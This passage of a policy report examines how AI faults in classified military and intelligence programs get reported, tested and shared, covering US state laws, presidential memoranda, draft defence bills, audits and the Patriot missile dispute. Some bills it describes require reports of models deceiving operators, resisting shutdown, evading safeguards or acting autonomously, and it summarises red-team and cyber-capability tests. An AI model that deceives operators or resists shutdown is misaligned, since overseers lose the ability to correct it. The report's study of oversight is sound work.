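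New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, gives developers 72 hours, less time than California allows, to report an incident to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. An earlier version tied its definition of an incident to the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or a billion dollars in damage. The final version adopts California's definition of a critical safety incident. Companies therefore have only one definition to learn, but New York would miss the same ordinary errors as California.

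Neither state is likely to become a good source of detailed lessons. California exempts the individual reports from its public records law, and from 2027 its Office of Emergency Services will publish an anonymised, aggregated summary each year.

### From Biden's memorandum to Trump's

Before June 2026, the main federal policy on AI in security programs was National Security Memorandum 25, the White House's *Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). President Biden issued it that October together with a framework for the agencies. The framework banned certain uses of AI and set minimum practices, including testing and continued monitoring, for "high-impact" ones. Agencies had to send the president's national security adviser a list of their high-impact uses every year. They also needed procedures for reporting and investigating misuse.

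Unusually, the framework did apply to classified systems. But its reports stayed within the government, and the term "misuse" poorly describes a case in which a careful analyst gets a wrong answer from a model. The memorandum was more open about testing, and routed voluntary testing of frontier models through a civilian agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology.

President Trump replaced all of this on 5 June 2026 with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). Its definitions include "AI incident response", which means preparing for, detecting, analysing, remedying and recovering from a loss of performance or data, whether the cause is a malfunction or an attack. The term does not appear again. The memorandum does not require any agency to have an incident response plan, and the definition does not include telling anyone else about an incident.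 The drafters may have cut a section and left its definition behind, or written the definition for guidance that was supposed to follow.

That guidance could matter more than the memorandum itself. The Committee on National Security Systems and the budget office had 90 days, until 3 September, to issue a policy for governing AI in national security systems, "including implementation and reporting requirements". A classified annex was due by the same date. It is unclear whether officials met either deadline. The committee publishes some of its policies and restricts others, so an outsider may not be able to tell a restricted policy from one that was never issued. The annex would be secret in any case, so the rule that determines whether a classified fault needs reporting could itself be classified.

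A few other provisions of the memorandum might help spread lessons from AI failures. It orders the defense and intelligence agencies to start exchanging AI data and models across separate classified networks, which might help one program find a fault that another had already seen. It also orders partnerships with willing companies, including joint red-teaming and shared threat intelligence, but their stated purpose is to protect American models from theft and attack. Standard test methods may also eventually become public, "where appropriate". None of these provisions requires an agency to tell a developer that its model makes a particular mistake.

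Another provision may slow down corrections coming the other way. Contracts must ensure that no company can materially modify an AI system that the government depends on without the government's knowledge and approval. The aim is reasonable, since a supplier should not be able to disable a weapon from its office. But a company that fixed a fault in its public model would need someone in the program to approve the same fix for the classified copy, and that person would need to understand why it mattered. (Kane and Chaudhry, whom an earlier section cited, also attribute to the memorandum a one-month deadline for deploying new models. The published text has no such deadline.)

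Opinions differ on how much the memorandum changed. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) calls it a decisive shift from putting governance first to putting speed first. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, takes a similar view in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). Nguyen and Horowitz are more favourable in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right*. Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, finds "more continuity than change" in the policy, though he doubts that people will trust this White House to carry it out. Nguyen, who was the National Security Agency's first chief responsible AI officer, points out that the new approach brings testing in-house and makes assurance a term of the contract.

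Horowitz seems closer to the truth on incident reporting, if only because there were so few rules to remove. Moving the tests in-house does more to weaken outside correction, because a civilian agency had at least some chance of noticing that a fault also affected civilians.

### The House's draft reporting program

The most complete proposal for reporting military AI incidents is section 1501 of the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, the annual defence policy bill. A subcommittee released the draft in May 2026. The law firm Wiley, in *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* (2026), called the proposal the first of its kind because no federal program comprehensively monitors AI incidents.

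Section 1501 would require the defense secretary to set up one reporting program for the whole department. A "covered AI incident" is an event in which an AI system does any of the following:

- causes unintended harm to operations, safety or security;
- operates outside its approved safety, legal or mission limits;
- performs materially worse in real or realistic conditions;
- behaves in a way that could foreseeably have led to significant unintended harm.

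The last item covers near misses, which the EU Act leaves out. The draft also covers vulnerabilities, meaning exploitable weaknesses or systemic problems that could affect a mission, compromise a system or cause unintended behaviour. In the invented example from the first section, the analyst's discovery that the model had labelled a clinic as an arms depot would count as an incident, and the model's way of merging conflicting documents would probably be a vulnerability.

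Classified systems are not exempt. The program would cover development, testing, purchase and operation anywhere in the department, which includes the National Security Agency and the Defense Intelligence Agency but not the CIA. Reports would go "promptly" to an official the secretary chooses, with no deadline set in hours or days. The official would decide whether each report needed a department-wide, program-level or local response. A department-wide problem would require a written correction plan and confirmation that the corrections were in place before the system could continue in operational use.

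If this worked, it would improve internal learning and correct faults in other military programs. The shipping analysts in the earlier example could get an alert about the clinic error without knowing to ask for it.

Service members, civilian employees and contractors at any level could report through a protected channel. The department could not punish a person for a good-faith report "on the basis of that report alone". Wiley notes that this may protect contractors less than they hope. The word "alone" is a weak point, because a manager who wants to punish someone can usually find a second reason. The clause also restrains only the department, so it may not stop a contractor from punishing its own engineer, although other whistleblower laws might. Wiley also objects that a developer might hesitate to show the Pentagon unfinished models if every weakness set off a report.

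The program would have to emphasise "dissemination of lessons learned, as appropriate", and the official could issue guidance and alerts. The draft does not specify who should receive them. One official could read "as appropriate" as permission to warn a developer, a hospital regulator or an ally, while another could decide that telling anyone outside the Pentagon was not appropriate. Every year from 2027 to 2031, the secretary would also have to report to the congressional defence committees on the number of incidents, recurring risks and corrections. The report would be unclassified, with an optional classified annex. It could easily become the best public source on military AI failures, but the committees would not have to publish it, and the useful details could go in the annex.

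The draft may never become law. The House passed the defence bill by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July (Lee, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*, 2026). Most Democrats opposed it because of the war in Iran, and Senate Democrats had blocked the Senate's version for the same reason a week earlier. There was still no single text in mid-October, when Cooper and Burke compared the House bill with the Senate committee's in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (2026). The full committee and the House could also have changed section 1501 after May, so the draft shows what a subcommittee wanted, not necessarily what the House approved.

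### Bills that put the duty on companies

Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, have proposed a different approach in their Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act, which would apply to companies with AI contracts worth $100 million or more. Vincent (2026) reports in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* that these companies would have 72 hours to tell the Pentagon about a national security incident such as the theft of model weights. They would have to report a material vulnerability or worrying model behaviour within seven days of discovering that the problem is material. They would also have to certify at least every 90 days that what they had told the Pentagon was still accurate and complete.

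The information would include who has access to the weights, suspected incidents, past evasions of safeguards and unprompted autonomous actions. Banks said the aim was to give the Pentagon "the visibility it needs to stop insider threats". The Pentagon would also issue voluntary guidance for these companies. In theory it could use that guidance to pass on a lesson from a classified program, but Vincent's account of the bill is mostly about security, which doesn't prevent errors such as a model getting dates wrong.

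Gillibrand had already introduced a broader bill of her own in June, the U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026). It has the same 72-hour and seven-day deadlines. The company would send its reports to the under secretary for research and engineering. The defense secretary would then pass them to recipients including the Pentagon's AI office, the National Security Agency's AI Security Center and Cyber Command, and could add other federal agencies. The armed services committees would get a notice within seven days, including when the department itself discovered the incident.

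Everyone on that list works for the federal government or in Congress. The secretary could add the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, and a warning might then reach hospitals. But the bill does not require this, and under one of its clauses it cannot be read to require disclosure inconsistent with the protection of classified information.

Gillibrand's bill would do more to improve the evidence. It would require logs, record-keeping and continuous monitoring before the department could deploy AI for high-consequence uses such as support for lethal targeting. A guaranteed log of Maven's recommendations would have helped investigators and Congress after Minab.

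Representative Nathaniel Moran's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), a House draft from June, would send reports to the Commerce Department instead. Developers of designated models would have seven days to report theft of model weights, dangerous capabilities in areas such as cyberattack or biological weapons, and behaviour such as deceiving operators or resisting shutdown. They would also have to report near misses that only luck kept from becoming incidents. The draft does not exempt military use, and it requires Commerce to protect classified material in the reports, so the drafters apparently expected some reports to contain it. But it exempts the reports from public disclosure and does not require developers to report ordinary factual errors, even ones that many people might act on.

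These bills are sensible for a government that wants to know what it is buying. They are based on the assumption that the company knows something the Pentagon doesn't. But when a fault first appears on a classified network, the Pentagon has information that the company lacks.

### Who would handle the reports?

The Pentagon would also need people to read the reports. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined Responsible AI, the Pentagon's program for safe and trustworthy AI. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* reports that the Pentagon had 378 AI use cases in February 2026. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the office running the program had filled only three of its ten authorised positions by then.

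The program's main forum for different parts of the department, a working council, did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), which summarises GAO's findings, officials blamed other priorities, including work on a toolkit for generative AI. Officials from four parts of the department told the auditors they had run into problems during that period that "would have benefited from collaboration". The Air Force, for example, had trouble finding out what others were doing while it built its own oversight system. The council has resumed meeting but still has no charter. The department agreed with GAO's recommendations to define the council's role and address its staffing needs.

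Those officials did not need to reveal anything to the public, and probably few of their problems were especially secret. They still could not easily learn from one another for most of a year, because nobody convened the meeting. So the fact that programs failed to share lessons is, alone, poor evidence that classification stopped them.

GAO also asked ten parts of the department about one AI use each. Four answered that none of the requirements for their system matched the Responsible AI principles, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system's outputs, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). Ten selected cases are weak evidence about the other 368. Still, a program that does not monitor its model's outputs will have few incidents to report under any law.

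Pentagon guidance has referred to a repository of the department's own AI incidents, but outsiders have little evidence that anyone uses it. The House subcommittee drafted a reporting program from scratch, which suggests that no working one existed. According to GAO's summary of what officials said, one branch of the Pentagon's AI office "plans" to gather and share lessons across the department. In an earlier review, GAO had found that the agencies it examined, including the Pentagon, were not yet systematically collecting lessons even from their AI purchases. GAO also noted, in a review of generative AI, that the department is exempt from the government-wide requirement to file an inventory of AI uses, so outsiders can't go through the 378 cases and ask about each. A small repository may still exist on a classified network.

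### Britain's internal rules

Britain's Ministry of Defence publishes more of its AI policy than most defence ministries do. Its directive on dependable AI, JSP 936, came out in November 2024. The directive requires each main part of the ministry to name a senior officer for responsible AI, and requires teams to assess and manage the risks of their systems for as long as they use them. Responsibility runs up through the ministry's hierarchy, and the directive does not appear to require anyone to tell an outside regulator, or other customers of a commercial model, about a fault.

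Older safety rules cover some of these incidents. British units must report accidents and near misses internally, and the Defence Safety Authority convenes inquiries into the most serious accidents. The ministry publishes many of the resulting reports with the sensitive parts removed, so if an autonomous vehicle ran over a soldier, a developer elsewhere might eventually read a fairly detailed account. A bad summary of two intelligence reports is not an accident under these rules, so probably nobody would convene an inquiry into it.

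### The same error in a hospital and a targeting cell

In the invented example, one model summarises intelligence reports for a targeting cell and patient records for a group of hospitals, and in both places it puts a new date on old content. Suppose first that someone catches the error each time. The EU Act, SB 53 and the RAISE Act require no report from either place. American rules on medical devices might require one for the hospital error. If the software counts as a device, its manufacturer has 30 days to tell the FDA about a malfunction that would be likely to cause death or serious injury if it recurred. But software that only summarises records may well not count as a device. For the targeting cell, the House draft would require a prompt internal report, but it is not law.

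Now suppose that nobody catches it. A patient dies of last year's dose, and a strike on the clinic kills the people inside.

| Rule | The patient's death | The strike on the clinic |
|---|---|---|
| EU rules for high-risk AI and medical devices | Manufacturer tells the national regulator within 10 days, if the software falls under either | No report; Article 2(3) excludes the system |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Model's developer tells the AI Office without undue delay | Unsettled |
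| US medical device rules, if the software is a device | Hospital tells the FDA and the manufacturer within 10 working days; manufacturer tells the FDA within 30 days | Do not apply |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Probably no report | Probably no report |
| US military rules on possible law-of-war violations | Do not apply | Unit reports a possible violation promptly up the chain of command |
| House draft, section 1501 | Does not apply | Report goes promptly to a designated Pentagon official |
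| Gillibrand's June bill | Developer may have to tell the Pentagon within 7 days | Same for the developer, if it finds out; Pentagon tells the armed services committees within 7 days |

Existing military rules require a report about the strike if it may have violated the law of war. But that report concerns the conduct of the attack, so its author could describe an outdated target record without mentioning that a model had put the wrong date on it.

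The hospital's report would be much more likely to help someone else, because the FDA publishes device reports in a searchable database. The hospital can also warn other hospitals whether or not the law requires it, while the analyst in the targeting cell isn't free to warn others.

Gillibrand's bill would increase this imbalance. It covers incidents relating to a contractor's model, not only to the copies the Pentagon uses. If the developer heard about the patient and judged that the same flaw could endanger military operations, it would have a week to tell the Pentagon. If the Pentagon found the flaw first, it would have a week to tell Congress but no deadline for telling the hospital.

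## Can anyone outside a classified program repeat its tests or probe its systems?

Testing by other people may still reveal a fault that nobody has to report. People without a clearance can usually test only the commercial version of a model, and the company that built it may see little of how it behaves on a classified network. A few cleared reviewers can examine classified systems but can publish only part of what they find. Since June 2026, the US government has also kept secret some of its testing of models that companies sell to the public.

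### What a replication needs

Independent testers need at least five things to replicate a result.

| What they need | Why the result depends on it | Is it usually secret? |
|---|---|---|
| Exact model version | Retraining or different safety settings can change the answers | The supplier's name is often public; the version and any changes to it usually aren't |
| Data | A model may do well on one kind of image or document and badly on another | Almost always, because the data show what sensors and sources can collect |
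| Prompts and instructions | Small changes in wording can change the output | Usually, if they mention targets or methods |
| Operating conditions | Weather, connected software and time pressure all affect errors | Usually, because they show where the system stops working |
| Scoring | Testers can count the same output as a success or a failure | It often could be public, but programs seldom publish it |

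An outsider who buys the same product may not get the version a classified program uses. In June 2025 Anthropic announced Claude Gov, a set of models only for national security customers, which refuse less often when users give them classified material. The Information reported in April 2026 that Google's classified agreement with the Pentagon commits the company to adjusting its safety settings and filters at the government's request. Careful testers inside and outside a program could therefore get different results from a model with the same name without either making a mistake.

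An accuracy figure is also hard to interpret without the number of trials. The Air Force general who said a target-recognition model was right about 25 percent of the time didn't say how many images it was tested on. If the model got five images right out of 20, its true accuracy could plausibly be between 11 and 47 percent. With 500 right out of 2,000, the range would be only 23 to 27 percent. Publishing the number of images would have revealed very little about the missile or the sensor.

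Outsiders can still attempt something close to a replication. In the invented case of the model that listed a clinic as an arms depot, a researcher could write 200 pairs of harmless, conflicting reports and count how often the commercial version puts a new date on old content. If this happens often, hospitals that use that version would learn that they have a problem. The targeting staff may still have one even if the researcher finds no errors, because their own instructions or connected software could be causing the error.

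### The 1991 Patriot dispute

The best-known outside attempt to check a secret success rate concerned the Patriot, long before the 2003 shootdowns. In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq fired modified Scud missiles at Saudi Arabia and Israel, and Patriot batteries tried to shoot them down. On 15 February, President George H. W. Bush told workers at Raytheon, the Patriot's manufacturer, that the system had intercepted 41 of the 42 Scuds it had engaged. After the war, the Army claimed a success rate of 80 percent in Saudi Arabia and 50 percent in Israel, but by April 1992 it had lowered those figures to about 70 and 40 percent.

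The Army's data on the engagements were classified, and nobody could repeat the engagements themselves. So Theodore Postol, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who had once advised the Navy, turned to television news footage. He and his colleague George Lewis went through the tapes frame by frame. They saw many Patriots explode far from their targets and many Scuds hit the ground and explode. They found no clear case of a destroyed warhead and concluded that the true success rate was probably below 10 percent and possibly zero.

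Defenders of the Patriot objected that news video, at about 30 frames a second, was too slow to show an interception. If two missiles approached each other at 3.5 kilometres a second, the gap between them would shrink by more than 100 metres between frames, so a tape couldn't show directly whether fragments of a Patriot had hit the Scud. Postol and Lewis answered that many of the misses were much larger than that, and that if a Scud's warhead exploded on the ground, the Patriot had clearly failed to destroy it. Physicists who later reviewed the debate for the American Physical Society found no sound technical reason to reject Postol and Lewis's main conclusion. However, the footage covered only some of the engagements, and these weren't a random sample.

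Part of the disagreement was about what counted as an interception. Brigadier General Robert Drolet told a House hearing in April 1992 that when Bush said "intercepted", he had meant only that a Patriot and a Scud had crossed paths in the sky. Listeners would naturally have understood the word differently, but by Drolet's definition, 41 out of 42 could be accurate even if most of the warheads reached the ground intact.

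Postol published his first long critique in the journal *International Security* in the winter of 1991–92. In March 1992, investigators from the Defense Investigative Service, which handled security clearances, told him that the article contained classified information. Postol said he had used only public sources. Both could have been right, because the rules allow officials to classify a combination of public facts if together they reveal something they don't reveal separately. Because Postol held a clearance, he risked breaking his secrecy agreement if he repeated his own published argument. He kept talking, and the government never prosecuted him. A younger researcher who needed a clearance to keep a job might well have stopped.

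Unlike Postol, the GAO had access to the Army's evidence. In September 1992 it reported that strong evidence of a destroyed warhead, such as Patriot fragments in the debris of a Scud, existed for only about 9 percent of engagements. The Army had high confidence in about 25 percent of engagements altogether, but for most of these the evidence showed only that a Patriot had come close.

The 9 percent figure is the share of Patriot engagements with strong proof of success. It is often mistakenly repeated as the Patriot's success rate, but some of the other engagements may have succeeded too. The GAO concluded that the data needed to determine how well the Patriot had performed didn't exist. Declassifying every document would not have supplied that data, because Army commanders had decided not to use portable data recorders, fearing that the recorders might shut the system down during an attack.

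Postol could challenge the Army's claims about Patriot missile interceptions because television cameras filmed the Scuds falling on cities, while an error in an AI summary of two intelligence reports produces no visible event that outsiders could record.

### What a developer can see

The company that trained a model would be well placed to repeat a test because it has the weights, the engineers and its own earlier results, but it also needs to know what happened. Sworn statements from the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon describe how little a developer may learn once its model runs on a classified network.

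In March 2026 government lawyers told a federal court in San Francisco that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation if it thought the Pentagon had crossed the company's limits. Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector business, denied in a sworn declaration that the company could do this. He said Anthropic had no back door or remote "kill switch", and its staff couldn't log in to a military system or see the prompts that military users typed. He also said an update would need the approval of the government and its cloud provider, Amazon Web Services. In April the federal appeals court in Washington asked both sides whether Anthropic could affect its models after delivery.

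Anthropic had a motive to play down its control, which the government accused it of having. Its statement that it can't see prompts is more credible than that motive suggests, because Anthropic made it under oath and the Pentagon, which controls the networks, was well placed to contradict it. The admission was also awkward for the company, because a developer that can't see prompts can't directly check whether a customer respects its ban on mass surveillance or whether the model makes mistakes.

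After American forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026, an Anthropic executive asked someone at Palantir whether Claude had been involved, according to an administration official quoted by Axios. Anthropic denied discussing specific operations with its partners beyond routine technical matters. If the official was right, Anthropic had to ask a contractor whether the military had used its model.

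OpenAI described a different arrangement on 28 February, just after agreeing to supply its models to the Pentagon's classified networks. The models would run only in the cloud, not on devices such as drones. The company would run its own safety software there, including classifiers (smaller models that detect or block particular uses), which it would keep updated. Engineers with security clearances would help the government, and cleared safety researchers would also be involved. The contract allowed all lawful uses, with stated limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons.

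As described, OpenAI's plan would give it much more visibility than Anthropic said it had. But the deployment had barely begun, and OpenAI did not specify which prompts and outputs its cleared staff could read. A classifier that looks for forbidden surveillance also isn't designed to flag a model's error about a building's date.

NSPM-11 also requires the government to approve updates to the classified copy, so that copy may come to differ from the public model. A replication on one would then be weaker evidence about the other.

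### Reviewers with clearances

Congress created the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 because many members doubted that the armed forces would judge their own weapons honestly. In an operational test, ordinary troops use a system in realistic conditions. The services run most of these tests themselves. The office approves their plans, examines the data and writes its own assessment for the defense secretary and Congress. It can therefore catch a bad test or a flattering interpretation of the results without repeating the test.

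Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* reports that in May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the office's authorised civilian positions from 126 to 30 and ended its contractor support within seven days. The number of positions had risen to 45 by that September. The number of programs the office oversaw fell from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025. It had about one authorised civilian position for every two programs before the cuts and, with 45 positions, one for nearly every four afterwards. This is only a rough measure of workload, because some positions were administrative and the count leaves out military staff.

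GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), published on 30 June, found that the cuts had reduced the office's capacity to oversee the 173 programs. Staff told the auditors they had to take on more programs, programs outside their expertise, or both. A halt in work under a support contract disrupted their access to test data for about two months. The office had also lost some of its secure workspaces, which made it harder to oversee tests involving classified information, because even reviewers with the right clearance need a suitable room to open the files.

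The GAO warned that more weapons might reach troops with undocumented shortcomings, but it made no formal recommendations and, as Defense News points out, didn't identify a weapon to which this had happened. The cuts aren't the only reason the oversight list is shorter, since some programs had finished testing and others had ended or merged. The middle tier of acquisition, a faster route for buying weapons that skips some of the usual steps, is more worrying for new technology. In February 2026 the office was overseeing just 15 of about 110 active efforts on that route. Hegseth's reorganisation had also eliminated the directorate for emerging technologies, although the office set up new units for cyber and space.

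The office publishes an unclassified annual report. Since the fiscal year 2021 edition, it has also produced a fuller version for officials and Congress, which includes controlled unclassified information that the public edition leaves out. For some programs, the public can therefore learn that a test took place without learning much about the result.

The Pentagon's inspector general can examine classified programs too. In January 2022 that office published an evaluation of how officials had monitored the contracts for Project Maven. The office recommended that officials document their procedures so that later AI projects could learn from them. The evaluation covered management and didn't measure the software's accuracy. By law, the defense secretary can stop an inspector general's audit that requires access to certain sensitive material, such as operational plans, but must explain the decision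 to Congress.

GAO auditors work for Congress, so they are more independent of the department. They normally let agencies review a draft for sensitive information, then publish a version without it. The Patriot percentages from 1992 show that a public version can still contain an important finding. Advisory boards such as the Defense Science Board also produce both secret and public work.

These reviewers can help a program correct its own faults, but they are less useful to an outside developer. The developer usually needs to know the conditions in which a fault appears, and a security officer may remove that information before anything else.

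### Invited red teams

The Pentagon has used red teams of cleared hackers for decades, and the public usually learns their results only in general terms. In October 2018 the GAO reviewed several years of cybersecurity tests on weapons under development. It reported that testers had taken control of systems with fairly simple tools, often without being noticed. One two-person team needed an hour to get into a system and a day to gain full control. The GAO didn't name the weapons or publish the methods.

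That report still described recurring weaknesses, such as poor password management, that an engineer at another company could check for. One program in the report had corrected only one of 20 vulnerabilities found in an earlier assessment. Red teams can find faults, but program managers have to accept that the faults matter, and officials at some programs dismissed test results as unrealistic.

The department has let many more people probe unclassified AI. In January 2024 its AI office opened a "bias bounty" to the public, with prizes for finding bias in a language model. Its Crowdsourced AI Red-Teaming program later ran a pilot on military medicine with Humane Intelligence, a non-profit. More than 200 clinicians and health analysts tested how three popular language models summarised clinical notes and answered medical questions. The department announced in January 2025 that the participants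 had found more than 800 potential vulnerabilities and biases.

The total of 800 doesn't show how often the models failed, because it depends on how many attempts people made and how many people reported the same problem. The department planned to build benchmark datasets from the findings so that testers could check later models for the same faults. It announced the total but not the individual findings, and so missed an opportunity for outside correction, because civilian hospitals use such models for similar summarising work and testers could have described the faults without identifying patients.

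A crowdsourced test works partly because people with different jobs try different things. On a Secret network, every tester would have to hold a clearance and have a need to know, and some systems would also require admission to a compartment. Most of the clinicians in the medical pilot probably would not have qualified to test a targeting model. A program could still invite outsiders to attack an unclassified copy that uses invented data, then have a smaller, cleared team try the successful methods on the real system.

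### Secret tests of commercial models

Government testers had begun to provide some independent evidence about commercial models. The Biden administration set up the AI Safety Institute within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. The center had voluntary testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. It later signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Companies gave it models before release, and it published some of its results.

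In June 2026 Trump administration officials told CAISI to pause its public reports while the government carried out a new executive order, the Wall Street Journal reported on 9 June, citing unnamed sources. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarises that report, names National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross as one of the officials responsible. The instruction came amid concern that people might use advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos, for cyberattacks or to develop biological weapons. CAISI could continue testing and share its results within the government.

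President Trump had signed the order, Executive Order 14409, on 2 June. Its text, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs officials to develop "a classified benchmarking process" for the cyber capabilities of AI models. A benchmark is a standard set of tasks on which testers can compare models. The process must also set the level of capability at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials. The government shares its assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

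The order separately calls for a voluntary framework under which companies can give the government access to covered models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. It states that nothing in that section authorises a mandatory licence. The secret tests cover only cyber capabilities, so tests like these would not have caught the error about the clinic. Other parts of the order are more open, including a clearinghouse to find weaknesses in ordinary software and distribute patches.

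A developer may be unable to repeat the test that put its model in the covered category. Even a company with cleared staff could find the result hard to use, because most of the people who build its models would not be allowed to see how the government reached it. A commentator quoted in *Trump signs executive order for AI testing* called the secrecy "egregious" for this reason and argued that lab employees and the public have a right to know how the system works.

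The order didn't classify the framework itself. On 3 August the White House said officials had finished it on time but wouldn't reveal its contents. According to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), an official said the government would not necessarily "broadcast" unclassified material to everyone. The next day, officials went over the framework with companies. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* reports that only participants would receive the details.

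Some of the framework's contents leaked. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reported that it seemed to cover closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, without clearly defining either phrase. It appeared to exclude open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. During the review, companies would hold a submitted model in a high-security environment, log access to it and limit their own employees' use of it.

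#### The government's reasons and its critics

The government has a serious reason to keep part of the testing secret. A benchmark for hacking ability may contain working attacks or unpatched software flaws, and publishing it could help attackers. The House Republican Policy Committee's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* defends the order as a way to give the government an "early look" at powerful models and their risks. A Semafor column adds that early knowledge of offensive cyber capabilities could be strategically valuable, and that a government would want to keep it private anyway. Keeping the questions secret also makes the test better, since developers can't train a model on the answers.

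None of these reasons requires keeping the framework unpublished. Publishing rules about who may submit a model, how long the review lasts and what happens to confidential data wouldn't show anyone how to attack a computer. The official's remark about broadcasting included no security reason either. The same Semafor column suggested, more mundanely, that the government doesn't yet have a good method to hide. That is plausible for a process only two months old, but outsiders can't check it without seeing the framework.

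On 26 June, Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, objected to the halt in publication. In a letter to Cairncross and the White House's science adviser, Michael Kratsios (Office of Senator Budd, 2026), he agreed that the National Security Agency's expertise was critical and that the country had to protect its technology from theft. But he argued that open findings help later researchers, and asked the administration to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". Much of the letter was about China. He praised CAISI for comparing Chinese models with American ones and for publicising security weaknesses in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

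Others worried more about who would control the tests. Representative Lori Trahan, who has co-sponsored a bill for civilian oversight of frontier AI, said such work belongs in an agency "where it can be seen and questioned", as Nolan reported. In September a coalition of groups from the left and right called for the framework to be published. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, noted that the government had largely left open-source developers out of the preview, so the biggest companies knew rules that their smaller competitors had to guess.

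The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* questions whether the framework is voluntary. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which removed them from public access. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The think tank firmly opposes the administration, and neither event proves that a company must pass the secret benchmark. But both give companies a good reason to cooperate. If they do, a wrong test result that nobody outside the government can check could delay a product.

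One compromise would let outside researchers repeat tests without publishing them. The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* describes a policy fellow's proposal that the Pentagon appoint federally funded research centers to assess the evaluation standards. These centers are private, non-profit organizations that work mainly for the government, and many of their staff have clearances. They could repeat a test and challenge its scoring. Because they depend on government money, Congress might want to receive some of their conclusions directly.

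#### What the government publishes now

CAISI soon resumed publishing, at least on Chinese models. On 17 July it released an assessment of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. CAISI (2026) judged the model's overall capabilities similar to those of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and reported mixed results for its safeguards. Six days later, CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) published a joint report, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), on a model from another Chinese company, Moonshot AI. CAISI later published an evaluation of GLM-5.3.

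*What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026) reports that the government adopted "super intelligence" as its term for artificial intelligence in the autumn, although some experts consider the phrase more aspirational than accurate. CAISI is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its NIST page still gives it the job of leading "unclassified evaluations" of national security risks, including those of American systems.

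In early December 2026, all the model evaluations on NIST's news list since the halt were of Chinese models. The June instruction may not be the main reason, because the last evaluation on the list that seems devoted to an American model is a joint British and American test from late 2024, and by the spring of 2026 the center was already publishing mostly about Chinese competitors. The halt may therefore have stopped fewer reports on American models than its critics feared. The review framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders didn't know about it, including which models it covers.

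The published reports also differ in how easily outsiders can check their results. Anyone with enough computing power can download GLM-5.2, and CAISI's full assessment includes appendices on its benchmarks and how it ran them. The Kimi K3 report also describes much of its method. One test was a public benchmark of 41 tasks from Carnegie Mellon University, and another gave the model ten attempts to attack a simulated company network, with a stated limit on how much text it could process.

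The same report includes American models for comparison, and its text gives the results of the most capable ones mostly as group averages. On the simulated network, they completed an average of 28.5 of 32 steps, against 17 for Kimi K3. The most capable closed models finished the whole attack in six and seven of ten attempts, but the text doesn't name them there. UK AISI and CAISI tested the closed American models with some of their safeguards switched off, which makes sense for measuring their full ability. But outside researchers can't normally obtain the models in that form, so they can't repeat the American half of the comparison.

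## What happens when near misses are published, and when they are not?

Outsiders who can't test a system may still learn from its near misses, if they hear of them. Near misses are far more common than disasters and often have the same causes, so they can show people a fault before it kills anyone. In 1931 Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, estimated that for every accident with a major injury there were 29 with minor injuries and 300 with none. Safety researchers have since criticized the ratio, partly because nobody can check the records he used and partly because trivial accidents, such as cut fingers in a factory, often have different causes from deadly ones, such as explosions. The most useful near misses are those that came closest to disaster.

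In the autumn of 1974, a United Airlines crew approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, descended too early because pilots and air traffic controllers understood the same clearance differently. The plane narrowly missed a ridge. United warned its own pilots but did not tell TWA, although no secrecy rule prevented it from doing so. Six weeks later, a TWA crew made the same mistake and hit the ridge, killing all 92 people on board.

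People can also draw the wrong lesson from a near miss. In experiments that Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley published in 2008, participants judged the manager of a space mission that had escaped failure by luck almost as favourably as one whose mission had gone smoothly.

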